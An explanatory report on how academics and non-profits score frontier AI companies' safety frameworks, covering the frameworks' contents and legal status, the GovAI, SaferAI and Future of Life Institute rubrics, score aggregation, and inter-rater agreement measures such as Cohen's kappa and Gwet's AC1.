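# Scoring frontier AI safety frameworks: rubrics, agreement between raters and sensitivity to cut-offs

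## What are safety frameworks, and why do outsiders score them?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from them. These risks are mostly help with chemical or biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models slipping out of human control. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. Academics and non-profit groups score these documents against lists of criteria and publish the results as percentages or letter grades. How much readers can trust a grade depends on who gave it, what written rules they followed and where they set the cut-offs between grades.

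### What a framework contains

A typical framework has four parts, which Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung set out in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Under risk identification, the company describes how a model could lead to catastrophe (its threat models) and sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which the risk would be unacceptable without further protection. Under risk assessment, it lists the tests it will run to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Under risk mitigation, it names the safeguards that go with each threshold, such as tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Risk governance covers who checks that staff follow the policy, who outside the company hears about test results, and how the policy may change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names five components in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* because it lists thresholds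 separately, but the content is much the same.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, one level above High, and so needed stronger safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

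Two careful readers could still value the biology commitment differently. It clearly requires the safeguards to come before the release, but "sufficiently" leaves the company to judge how much safety is enough, unless another passage defines it. A scorer has to decide which of these counts for more, and then do the same for dozens of other sentences. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how the frameworks change over time, Zhu (2026) traced 41 separate commitments from the first version of OpenAI's framework and 73 from the first version of Anthropic's.

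The documents also differ in what they try to do. By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks go beyond catastrophic risks and give much of their space to risks in particular domains, including unlawful discrimination. Scoring all twelve on one scale therefore means comparing documents with different aims.

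### Who publishes one now

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve companies have published one. The table lists the latest version of each framework that Zhu had collected by September 2026.

| Company | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2.0, July 2026 |
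| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
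| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 |

The dates matter because companies revise their frameworks, so an older score may not apply to the current version. Meta's earlier framework barred staff from releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, while the 2026 version allows them to deploy it with mitigations. OpenAI's entry may also soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework.

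### How the documents acquired legal force

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management by AI companies as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legally required.

In the European Union, companies can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must keep a safety framework, assess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. They must also define risk tiers that are "measurable", a requirement that a scorer can check.

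California went further with Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. They must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and the duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

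New York copied much of this. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it. The New York State Senate's text requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

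The Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and meet other duties such as incident reporting, but they don't have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. The requirement for an annual independent audit starts on the same day as the framework duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither of the other two states requires such an audit.

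None of the three states sets a standard of quality for the framework. The Illinois Act, which follows the same template as the others, lists ten topics and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. A frank description of a weak approach would appear to satisfy that wording. The Illinois auditor reports on compliance with the statute and on internal controls, but has no duty to say whether the company's thresholds are sensible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists what detail to expect of a framework among the choices California makes in implementing its law. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals, and for now judging whether a framework is any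 good falls largely to outsiders.

The state laws also define catastrophe more broadly than Alaga and colleagues did. In all three states, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Alaga and colleagues used 10,000 deaths or $100 billion, a threshold they called somewhat arbitrary. A framework could therefore cover "catastrophic risk" under their definition but leave gaps under the legal one.

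### What scoring is for

One use of scoring a safety framework is to find its gaps, much as peer review does for a scientific paper. A company learns far more about these gaps from scores on individual criteria, such as a zero on external audits, than from an overall score of 58%.

Comparing companies requires more reliable scores. If one framework gets 75% and another 74%, the ranking is meaningful only if a second group of scorers would have put them in the same order.

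Regulators are a third audience. According to Alaga and colleagues, officials may need to check whether a company has the particular kind of framework the rules prescribe. Their job is much harder if the rules require only that risk be acceptable, because they must then judge whether the framework would achieve that. Both tasks take skills that regulators need time to build, so Alaga and colleagues argue for starting before the law requires it.

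Outsiders also score frameworks to put pressure on companies. A company that wants to look responsible may improve its framework after a poor grade, and its rivals may then try to overtake it. Alaga and colleagues expect this "race to the top" especially where the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. Legitimacy is fragile, because a company can easily dismiss a bad grade if it can show that the grade depended on one scorer's reading of one sentence. Published grades can also protect the public from "safety washing", where a company presents its framework as better than it is, but a careless high grade would make the company's claims more convincing.

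### From the 2023 rapid review to 2026

The first exercise to score several companies' policies predates most of the frameworks. On 27 October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the recommended practices in a rapid review with 15 scorers. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it failed, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic scored 82% of the maximum, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

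One point out of 84 is about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI would draw level with the two companies just above it if one of its practices moved from "maybe" to "meets". The reviewers had at least two people assign and check every score, and they opened their spreadsheet so that readers could try other scores and see how the totals changed. They don't report how often the scorers agreed, which readers would need to know to judge whether a one-point gap is real.

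Later assessments have covered more companies and used finer lists:

- Alaga and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria in 2024, illustrated with sample grades for unnamed frameworks.
- SaferAI, a non-profit, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and went on to rate companies' risk management.
- The Future of Life Institute has issued its AI Safety Index since December 2024, with letter grades for company conduct in general as well as for frameworks.
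- METR has recorded since August 2024 which elements each framework contains, without grading them.
- Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria in December 2025, in what Zhu calls the most thorough assessment to date.
- Zhu turned in 2026 from the quality of a single version to the changes between versions, and found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere.

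### Two teachers and one essay

The terms for judging such exercises come from measurement in general and can be illustrated with two teachers marking the same essay. They use a rubric, which is a fixed list of things to mark, with a scale and written rules for awarding each point on it. Each item on the list, such as use of evidence, is a criterion. The description of what earns a given point is an anchor. For example, an essay might get three points if every main claim rests on a quotation and two if most of them do. The teachers are the raters. In framework scoring, a rater can be a person or a language model.

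Now suppose the teachers work separately and give the same marks. This is good inter-rater reliability, meaning that independent raters reach the same scores when they apply the same rubric to the same text. If their marks differ, one teacher may be consistently stricter, or the anchors may be too vague to decide the hard cases. The 2023 review's middle score, "Maybe meets best practice", is vague in this way because it doesn't specify how much doubt warrants that score.

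A mark is valid if it measures what the school says it measures. Two teachers who both reward long essays without noticing would agree closely, but they would be measuring length. Scores for company policies can have a similar problem. Anthropic lost most of its points in 2023 on controls over input data, and the reviewers thought it had misunderstood the government as asking only about user data. The low score fairly reflected what Anthropic had written, but it was much weaker evidence of how the company handled its training data, since Anthropic had not addressed that question.

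A published grade raises two separate questions, how good the framework is and how good the assessment of it is. A careful assessor may rightly give a weak framework a low score, and someone who only skimmed a strong one may give it a high score. Readers can't tell from the grade alone how careful the assessment was. In the 2023 review, all six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that this was because the government had worded the practice too broadly.

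## How does a rubric turn a framework into a score?

Before reading any frameworks, an assessor has to decide which documents count, how to divide the subject into criteria, what earns each point on the scale and how to combine the points into a result. Two assessors who choose differently can give the same document very different scores, even if neither makes a mistake.

Alaga and colleagues published a short rubric for others to use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies with SaferAI's much longer rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses SaferAI's list of topics, but a panel of experts assigns the grades.

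### Which documents and versions count

SaferAI now scores only the framework. Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside a new model. Stelling and colleagues dropped these partly because a framework sets out what a company promises to do, while a paper may describe something it did once. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has listed in advance. If the current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether it continued. Large companies also publish more than small ones, which would give them more chances to earn points, and system cards vary in detail even within one company.

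The choice affects the rankings. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that covers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release. It would be a mistake to read their ranking as a verdict on the two companies' safety work in general.

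The Future of Life Institute considers a much wider range of evidence. Its reviewers receive public documents, press reports, benchmark results and the answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned in 2026. They also receive notes on Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European disclosure practices. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, so SaferAI had nothing of theirs to score, but the institute gave each a D- for safety frameworks. It attributes these ratings largely to the rules the two companies operate under in China.

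An assessor also has to decide which version of a framework to score. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4. Five other companies have also issued new versions in 2026, so the paper's scores for half of the twelve companies describe texts no longer in force. SaferAI itself updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the paper's figures are best read as a record of 2025.

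### What one criterion covers

Alaga and colleagues assess a framework in three categories: effectiveness (would it keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?), adherence (will the company follow it?) and assurance (can outsiders check either of these?). They divide the categories into seven criteria with 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
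| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

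These criteria are broad. To grade credibility, a rater has to judge whether the evidence supports the company's choice of threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards, and give a single letter grade. The indicators are meant to guide that judgement. Alaga and colleagues advise against grading all 21 indicators separately because it would usually take too long. They accept that a grade on such a broad criterion shows a company what to improve but not how to improve it.

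SaferAI's 65 criteria are much narrower. They fall under four dimensions, with 9 on identifying risks, 15 on analysing and evaluating them, 21 on treating them and 20 on governance. Stelling and colleagues took this structure from an earlier SaferAI framework that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a short checklist. For example, Anthropic earned 100% on evaluation frequency because it was the only company to say how often it would test its models by both elapsed time and added computing power. SaferAI scored twelve companies on every criterion, and published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

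In a long list, some criteria overlap. Nine of the 65 criteria concern work by third parties, such as validating risk models, repeating the company's tests or auditing compliance. When xAI weakened its promise of external red-teaming in August 2025, it lost points on three criteria. The weight of outside testing in the total therefore depends on how many criteria mention it. The triple loss may still be fair, since outside testing is useful in several places. Alaga and colleagues, by contrast, give external scrutiny one criterion out of seven.

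SaferAI also set its standard well above current practice, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. On three criteria, every company scored zero. One of these requires a company to state the risk it will accept as a number that combines severity and probability. These zeros lower every total without affecting the ranking. A score of 34% therefore measures a company against SaferAI's standard, not against its best competitors.

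### The scale and its anchors

Alaga and colleagues use six grades, from A for a gold standard to F for substandard. They define each grade by how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework earns a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable areas for improvement and shows effort just short of what the stakes warrant. It earns a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially, has major areas for improvement and shows effort that doesn't match the stakes.

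The three tests can produce different results. A company might do nearly everything current science allows, which leaves little room for improvement, and still fall far short of what is needed to address a catastrophic risk. Graders have no rule for deciding which test should take priority. Alaga and colleagues do warn that the grades may be hard to tell apart, particularly in the middle of the scale.

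SaferAI's earlier system graded companies out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reserved the label "strong" for grades above 4. The current scale has seven points:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse and underdeveloped detail |
| 50% | Moderate treatment with a structured approach, but important gaps |
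| 75% | Substantial detail with only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including nuances and edge cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The points on the scale are closer together at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to separate nothing from almost nothing than to separate two middling efforts. As a result, a rater who is unsure about a score in the middle of the scale must change it by 25 points or leave it alone. Other assessments, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and a study of companies' promises to the White House, use yes-or-no indicators, which have no middle scores.

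All 65 criteria share these anchors. The checklist lists what a rater should look for, and the anchors describe how thorough the treatment must be, but no rule links the checklist to the anchors. If a framework meets two of the three items on a checklist, the rater still has to decide whether the missing item is an "important" gap or a "minor" one.

Raters can't apply the upper anchors without judging quality, although Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. The full text of the 75% anchor requires the approach to demonstrate "expertise", and the 90% anchor requires mastery of the subject. The anchors also refer repeatedly to implementation, which is hard to see from a policy document alone.

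### "May" and "will"

SaferAI scores wording such as "we may consider external testing" below a firm commitment, because a company can skip the test and still comply. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders see in advance what a company will do, and that the word "may" leaves this unclear. On some criteria, a company can make up for weaker commitments by letting independent auditors check its practice.

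The effect of wording on a score is clearest when a company rewrites a sentence. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release, and SaferAI lowered the company's score for monitoring of safeguards. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025 and lost points on four criteria.

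SaferAI has no fixed deduction, though, and its raters did not always separate firm wording from soft. Four companies scored 50% on whether they define their safeguards against misuse precisely. G42 defined its measures in detail for three of its four risk levels. Google DeepMind described measures that its response "may include", and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. Each score may be defensible on its own, but a gap in coverage and a lack of commitment received the same score. A rule that capped uncommitted measures at 25%, for example, would have separated them.

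In the GovAI rubric, vague wording mainly lowers the grade for transparency, where commitments must be precise to count as clear. A hedged promise might therefore lower only one of a company's seven grades, while under SaferAI's rule it can lower the score wherever it appears.

Penalising "may" also has a drawback, because a company can raise its score by promising more than it will deliver. Stelling and colleagues note that public assessments might encourage this, and that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results.

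### Who gives the scores

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric:

- **Survey.** Independent experts grade each criterion and can add their reasons. Ideally more than 20 take part, although so many qualified people may be hard to find. The organisers report the average grade and can also report how far the experts disagreed. This is the cheapest method, but a questionnaire leaves little room for context.
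- **Delphi study.** Experts first fill in the same survey. They then see the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may revise their answers. They can hear arguments they had missed, but they may also drift towards the most prominent person in the room. The workshops take time to arrange, which can lower the response rate.
- **Audit.** Auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential documents and staff. They can learn things that no outsider could, at greater cost, and they depend on the company's cooperation.

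The grading method matters more for some criteria than for others. An outsider can judge from the text whether commitments are clear, but a grader needs access to the company to find out whether staff have enough resources or the right incentives. Alaga and colleagues recommend audits particularly for four of the seven criteria, namely credibility and the three adherence criteria. They also concede that few people have the expertise to grade criteria such as credibility and robustness, and that grades may be inconsistent because the concepts are hard to measure objectively.

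At SaferAI, one researcher scored the three dimensions on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored governance. Based on the number of criteria, the first gave 540 of the 780 initial scores and the second gave 240. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The reviewers therefore saw one researcher's score for each criterion before they formed their own.

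SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. A framework written with SaferAI's help is more likely to use SaferAI's concepts, which would make it easier to match to the checklists, but this doesn't show that G42's score is too high.

A panel of seven experts in AI research and governance grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. In 2026 it included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The index covers six domains, and reviewers grade only those that suit their expertise. One domain is safety frameworks, which uses SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators. The institute's staff prepare a grading sheet with the evidence, drawing partly on SaferAI's material. Each reviewer then gives a company one letter grade for the whole domain and may add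 a short justification. The grading sheets contain a scale based on absolute standards, so reviewers aren't supposed to grade on a curve. The institute publishes the average grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

### From single scores to a total

SaferAI's rubric is a tree. Each of the four dimensions carries 25% of the total and splits into branches with weights of their own. Multiplying the weights along a branch shows what one criterion contributes. Covering the main risks in the literature makes up 50% of its branch, which makes up 40% of risk identification, which makes up 25% of the total:

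0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05

The criterion is worth 5% of the total. At the other end of the range, a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators is worth about 0.2%. Some of this difference arises because risk identification has 9 criteria and risk treatment has 21, but both dimensions carry the same weight, so a criterion on risk treatment counts for less on average. Stelling and colleagues set the weights according to their own view of what matters for managing risk.

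For a few criteria, however, if outside verification of a company's safeguards scores higher than the company's own description and proof of them, the verification score replaces the other two.

Under this scheme, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. They take this as a sign that companies could do much better by copying one another, above all in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed the methods.

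The 51% is probably too high. It is based on the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so a rater who is too generous to one company is likely to raise the figure, while one who is too harsh usually has no effect on it.

SaferAI published the weights and the individual scores, so readers can repeat the arithmetic, but the results don't always match. Amazon's 74% for security measures requires weights of 60% and 40% on its scores of 90% and 50%, but the appendix gives the first weight as 35%. The main text and the appendix also give slightly different totals. Anthropic has 34% in the main text and 35% in the appendix, and the combined best practice is 51% in one and 52% in the other. In risk analysis and evaluation, OpenAI leads with 28% in the main table, while Meta leads with 30% in the appendix. These discrepancies are small, but the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is also small.

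Alaga and colleagues recommend against an overall grade. Their example is a framework with an A on five criteria and an F on credibility and robustness. If the grades A to F count as 5 to 0, it averages 3.6, between a C and a B, although nobody has reason to think it would keep anyone safe. Since readers may average the grades anyway, they suggest in a footnote that one could multiply the three categories, each with its own weight:

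(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

In this formula, a zero for effectiveness makes the whole product zero, which resolves the problem in the example. The weights, however, don't affect the ranking, because they multiply together into one constant, w₁w₂w₃, that scales every framework's result equally. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to use the weights as exponents.

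The Future of Life Institute converts reviewers' letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may base a grade mostly on governance and another mostly on thresholds.

### A worked example

SaferAI's criterion 2.1.1.1 concerns risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. To satisfy it, a framework must state a tolerance clearly and explicitly for each risk domain. The tolerance can be a described scenario instead of a number.

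xAI's framework contains a threshold for misuse. It refers to events that cause "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It has no tolerance for loss of control. SaferAI gave it 50%.

That score is easy to defend. The passage is explicit, covers weapons and cyberattacks, and gives figures, which the criterion doesn't require. It sets no tolerance for loss of control, which is a serious omission, but the 50% anchor allows for "important gaps".

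A stricter rater could give 25%. The criterion covers all risks, and xAI addresses only one of the two ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe. The passage is also short, and it describes a level of harm without stating that xAI would accept anything below it. The 25% anchor, "Partially addressed with limited information", fits this reasonably well. The rater shouldn't also deduct points for the lack of a probability, because the next criterion covers that.

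Much of this disagreement is about how to count domains. xAI has covered two out of three if weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control count as separate domains, but one out of two if weapons and cyberattacks count together as misuse. The checklist doesn't specify which count is right.

It is also unclear whose list of domains applies. Meta scored 75% on this criterion because it describes unacceptable outcomes for each of its domains. But only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four domains that SaferAI suggests, so Meta must have left out at least one. If "each risk domain" means each domain the company chose to include, a company could raise its score on this criterion by dropping a domain for which it hasn't defined a risk tolerance, though it would lose points under coverage of known risks.

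A rater's choice between 25% and 50% on one criterion has less effect on scores higher up the tree. With 50%, xAI gets 13% for setting a risk tolerance, and with 25% it would get 7%. Its score for risk analysis and evaluation would fall from 21% to 19%, and its overall score by about 0.6 of a percentage point. That hardly changes the total, but a company that wants to know how well it has defined its tolerance would see that score nearly halved. If a rater is consistently strict, the small differences on 65 criteria also add up instead of cancelling out.

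### Fixed rubrics and expert discretion

A fixed rubric lets a company or an outsider trace a score to the passage, criterion and reason behind it. If xAI disputes its 50%, it can argue about those specifics. Fixed criteria also make it possible to track changes to a framework, as SaferAI did when xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs. The first ratings are harder to compare with later ones, because the scope changed after 2024 and the later ratings exclude documents that the first ones used.

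The method is weak because it largely rewards companies for having the right sections in the document. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that would score well on capability thresholds because it defines them well, even though it sets them too high to catch dangerous models. A company could also earn points for hiring outside auditors who lack the skill or independence to find anything. As companies learn the criteria, they can also write their frameworks to match.

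An expert can see that a threshold is too high and mark the framework down for it. Alaga and colleagues see the looseness of their criteria as partly a strength because it leaves room for such judgments, and nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. Experts can also account for developments that the rubric's designers didn't foresee, without waiting for a new edition. Averaging several people's grades reduces the effect of any one person's quirks.

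Readers cannot check how the reviewers reached a grade. Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks in the 2026 index, but because the reviewers chose their own weights and their grades are confidential, nobody outside can tell whether they all thought the framework fairly good or split between an A and a D. Confidentiality may, however, help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with professionally. Grades are also harder to compare over time, because a grade may change when the panel does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators and keeping the grades consistent.

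The two approaches differ most when a company changes a commitment that some people consider essential. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short. SaferAI's rubric gives the policy on halting development 3.25% of the total weight, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it under version 2.2, so even a zero would have lowered its total by only 1.6 percentage points. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote that such retreats by several companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and each reviewer could let that decide the grade. People who think a framework is worthless without a credible commitment to stop will find SaferAI's deduction absurdly small. Fixing the weight in advance will appeal more to those who see the pause as one safeguard among many, because it prevents a reviewer's strong feelings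 about the pause from outweighing everything else.

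## How is agreement between raters measured?

Two raters might grade the same framework differently, whether they use a fixed checklist or expert judgement. The simplest way to check is to have them score it separately and calculate their raw agreement, which is the share of criteria on which they give the same score. If they each judge 60 criteria as met or unmet and match on 54, their raw agreement is 90%.

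Two raters will agree by chance on many criteria, even if neither has read the framework. If each answers "unmet" at random 85% of the time, they will both say "unmet" on about 72% of the criteria (0.85 × 0.85) and both say "met" on about 2%, so their raw agreement will be about 75%. If each says "unmet" half the time, they will agree on about 50%. A reader who sees only "90% agreement" can't tell which of these baselines applies.

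Researchers often report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave none.

### Correcting for chance with kappa

The usual correction is kappa, which Cohen (1960) introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

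Expected agreement is how often the raters would match by chance if each kept their own proportions of "met" and "unmet" but assigned them independently of the other rater. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected, and negative when they match less often.

Two invented frameworks show how it works. Raters A and B judge each one against 60 criteria.

| Framework | Both say met | Both say unmet | Only A says met | Only B says met |
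|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 27 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Weaker | 6 | 48 | 3 | 3 |

Raw agreement is 54 out of 60, or 90%, for both frameworks. With the stronger framework, each rater says "met" 30 times out of 60, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

With the weaker framework, each rater says "met" only 9 times, or 15% of the time. Expected agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and

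κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

The raters disagreed on six criteria in each framework. In the stronger framework, they agreed on 27 of the 33 criteria that at least one rater found met. In the weaker one, they agreed on 6 of the 12 that at least one rater found met.

### Why this matters for safety frameworks

Real frameworks look more like the weaker example. Companies scored so low on SaferAI's rubric that a yes-or-no version would probably get mostly "no" answers, which would put kappa well below raw agreement.

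Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how large it can get. The model assumes that a rater is as good at recognising a met criterion as an unmet one, and that the two raters make their mistakes independently. If both classify a share *a* of the criteria correctly, and a share *P* of the criteria is really met, then

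κ = (2a − 1)² P(1 − P) ÷ [(2a − 1)² P(1 − P) + (1 − raw agreement) ÷ 2]

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time have a raw agreement of 90.5%, regardless of how many criteria the framework meets. But their kappa is 0.81 if the framework meets half the criteria, 0.61 if it meets one in ten and 0.25 if it meets one in fifty. The same raters would therefore look less reliable on a framework that meets few criteria, and an assessor who compared kappas across companies might wrongly conclude that such a framework was harder to read.

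The low kappa reflects a real problem with the ratings. If one criterion in fifty is met, a rater who is right 95% of the time will correctly say "met" on 1.9% of the criteria and wrongly say it on 4.9%, so most of that rater's findings of "met" will be mistakes.

The same thing happens with real scores. In *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), two language models graded answers to medical questions. On criteria about health equity, they matched 91.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.153. On criteria about following instructions, they matched 85.7% of the time and kappa was 0.641. Judged by raw agreement, the equity scores would have seemed more reliable. Maurya and colleagues attribute the low kappa to lopsided scores and to criteria that were hard to apply consistently, but kappa alone can't separate those two causes.

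### The dispute over AC1

Gwet thinks kappa overestimates how much agreement is due to chance when nearly all the answers are the same. In one example, two raters classify 125 cases as positive or negative. Both say "positive" on 118 and they disagree on the other 7. They agree on 94% of the cases, yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. It starts from the idea that raters guess only on some cases, the ones they are unsure about, and that a guess is like the toss of a fair coin. When at least one rater guesses, they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "met" answers. This equals 1 if the answers split evenly and approaches 0 if they are nearly all the same. Half of it gives the expected chance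 agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

For the stronger framework, 2p(1 − p) is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the weaker one, 2p(1 − p) is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.255) ÷ 0.745, or about 0.87. So with the same number of disagreements, kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.61 when fewer criteria are met, while AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the term 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two raters disagree if they answer independently and say "met" equally often. In the weaker example, the baseline is 0.745 for kappa and 0.255 for AC1, which add up to 1. They find it counterintuitive that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement.

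They also show that AC1 can be high when raters agree no more often than chance would predict. In one of their examples, both raters say "yes" 90% of the time and match on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible with those proportions. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The random raters at the start of this section, who each said "unmet" 85% of the time, have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.66.

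AC1 has many supporters. Xie (2013) argues that it is the better choice for unordered categories. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend it after three evaluators judged the quality of 57 clinical trials, a task similar to scoring safety frameworks. Gwet also claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke find this unconvincing because Gwet measures the bias against a "true" reliability that comes from the same model of guessing as AC1.

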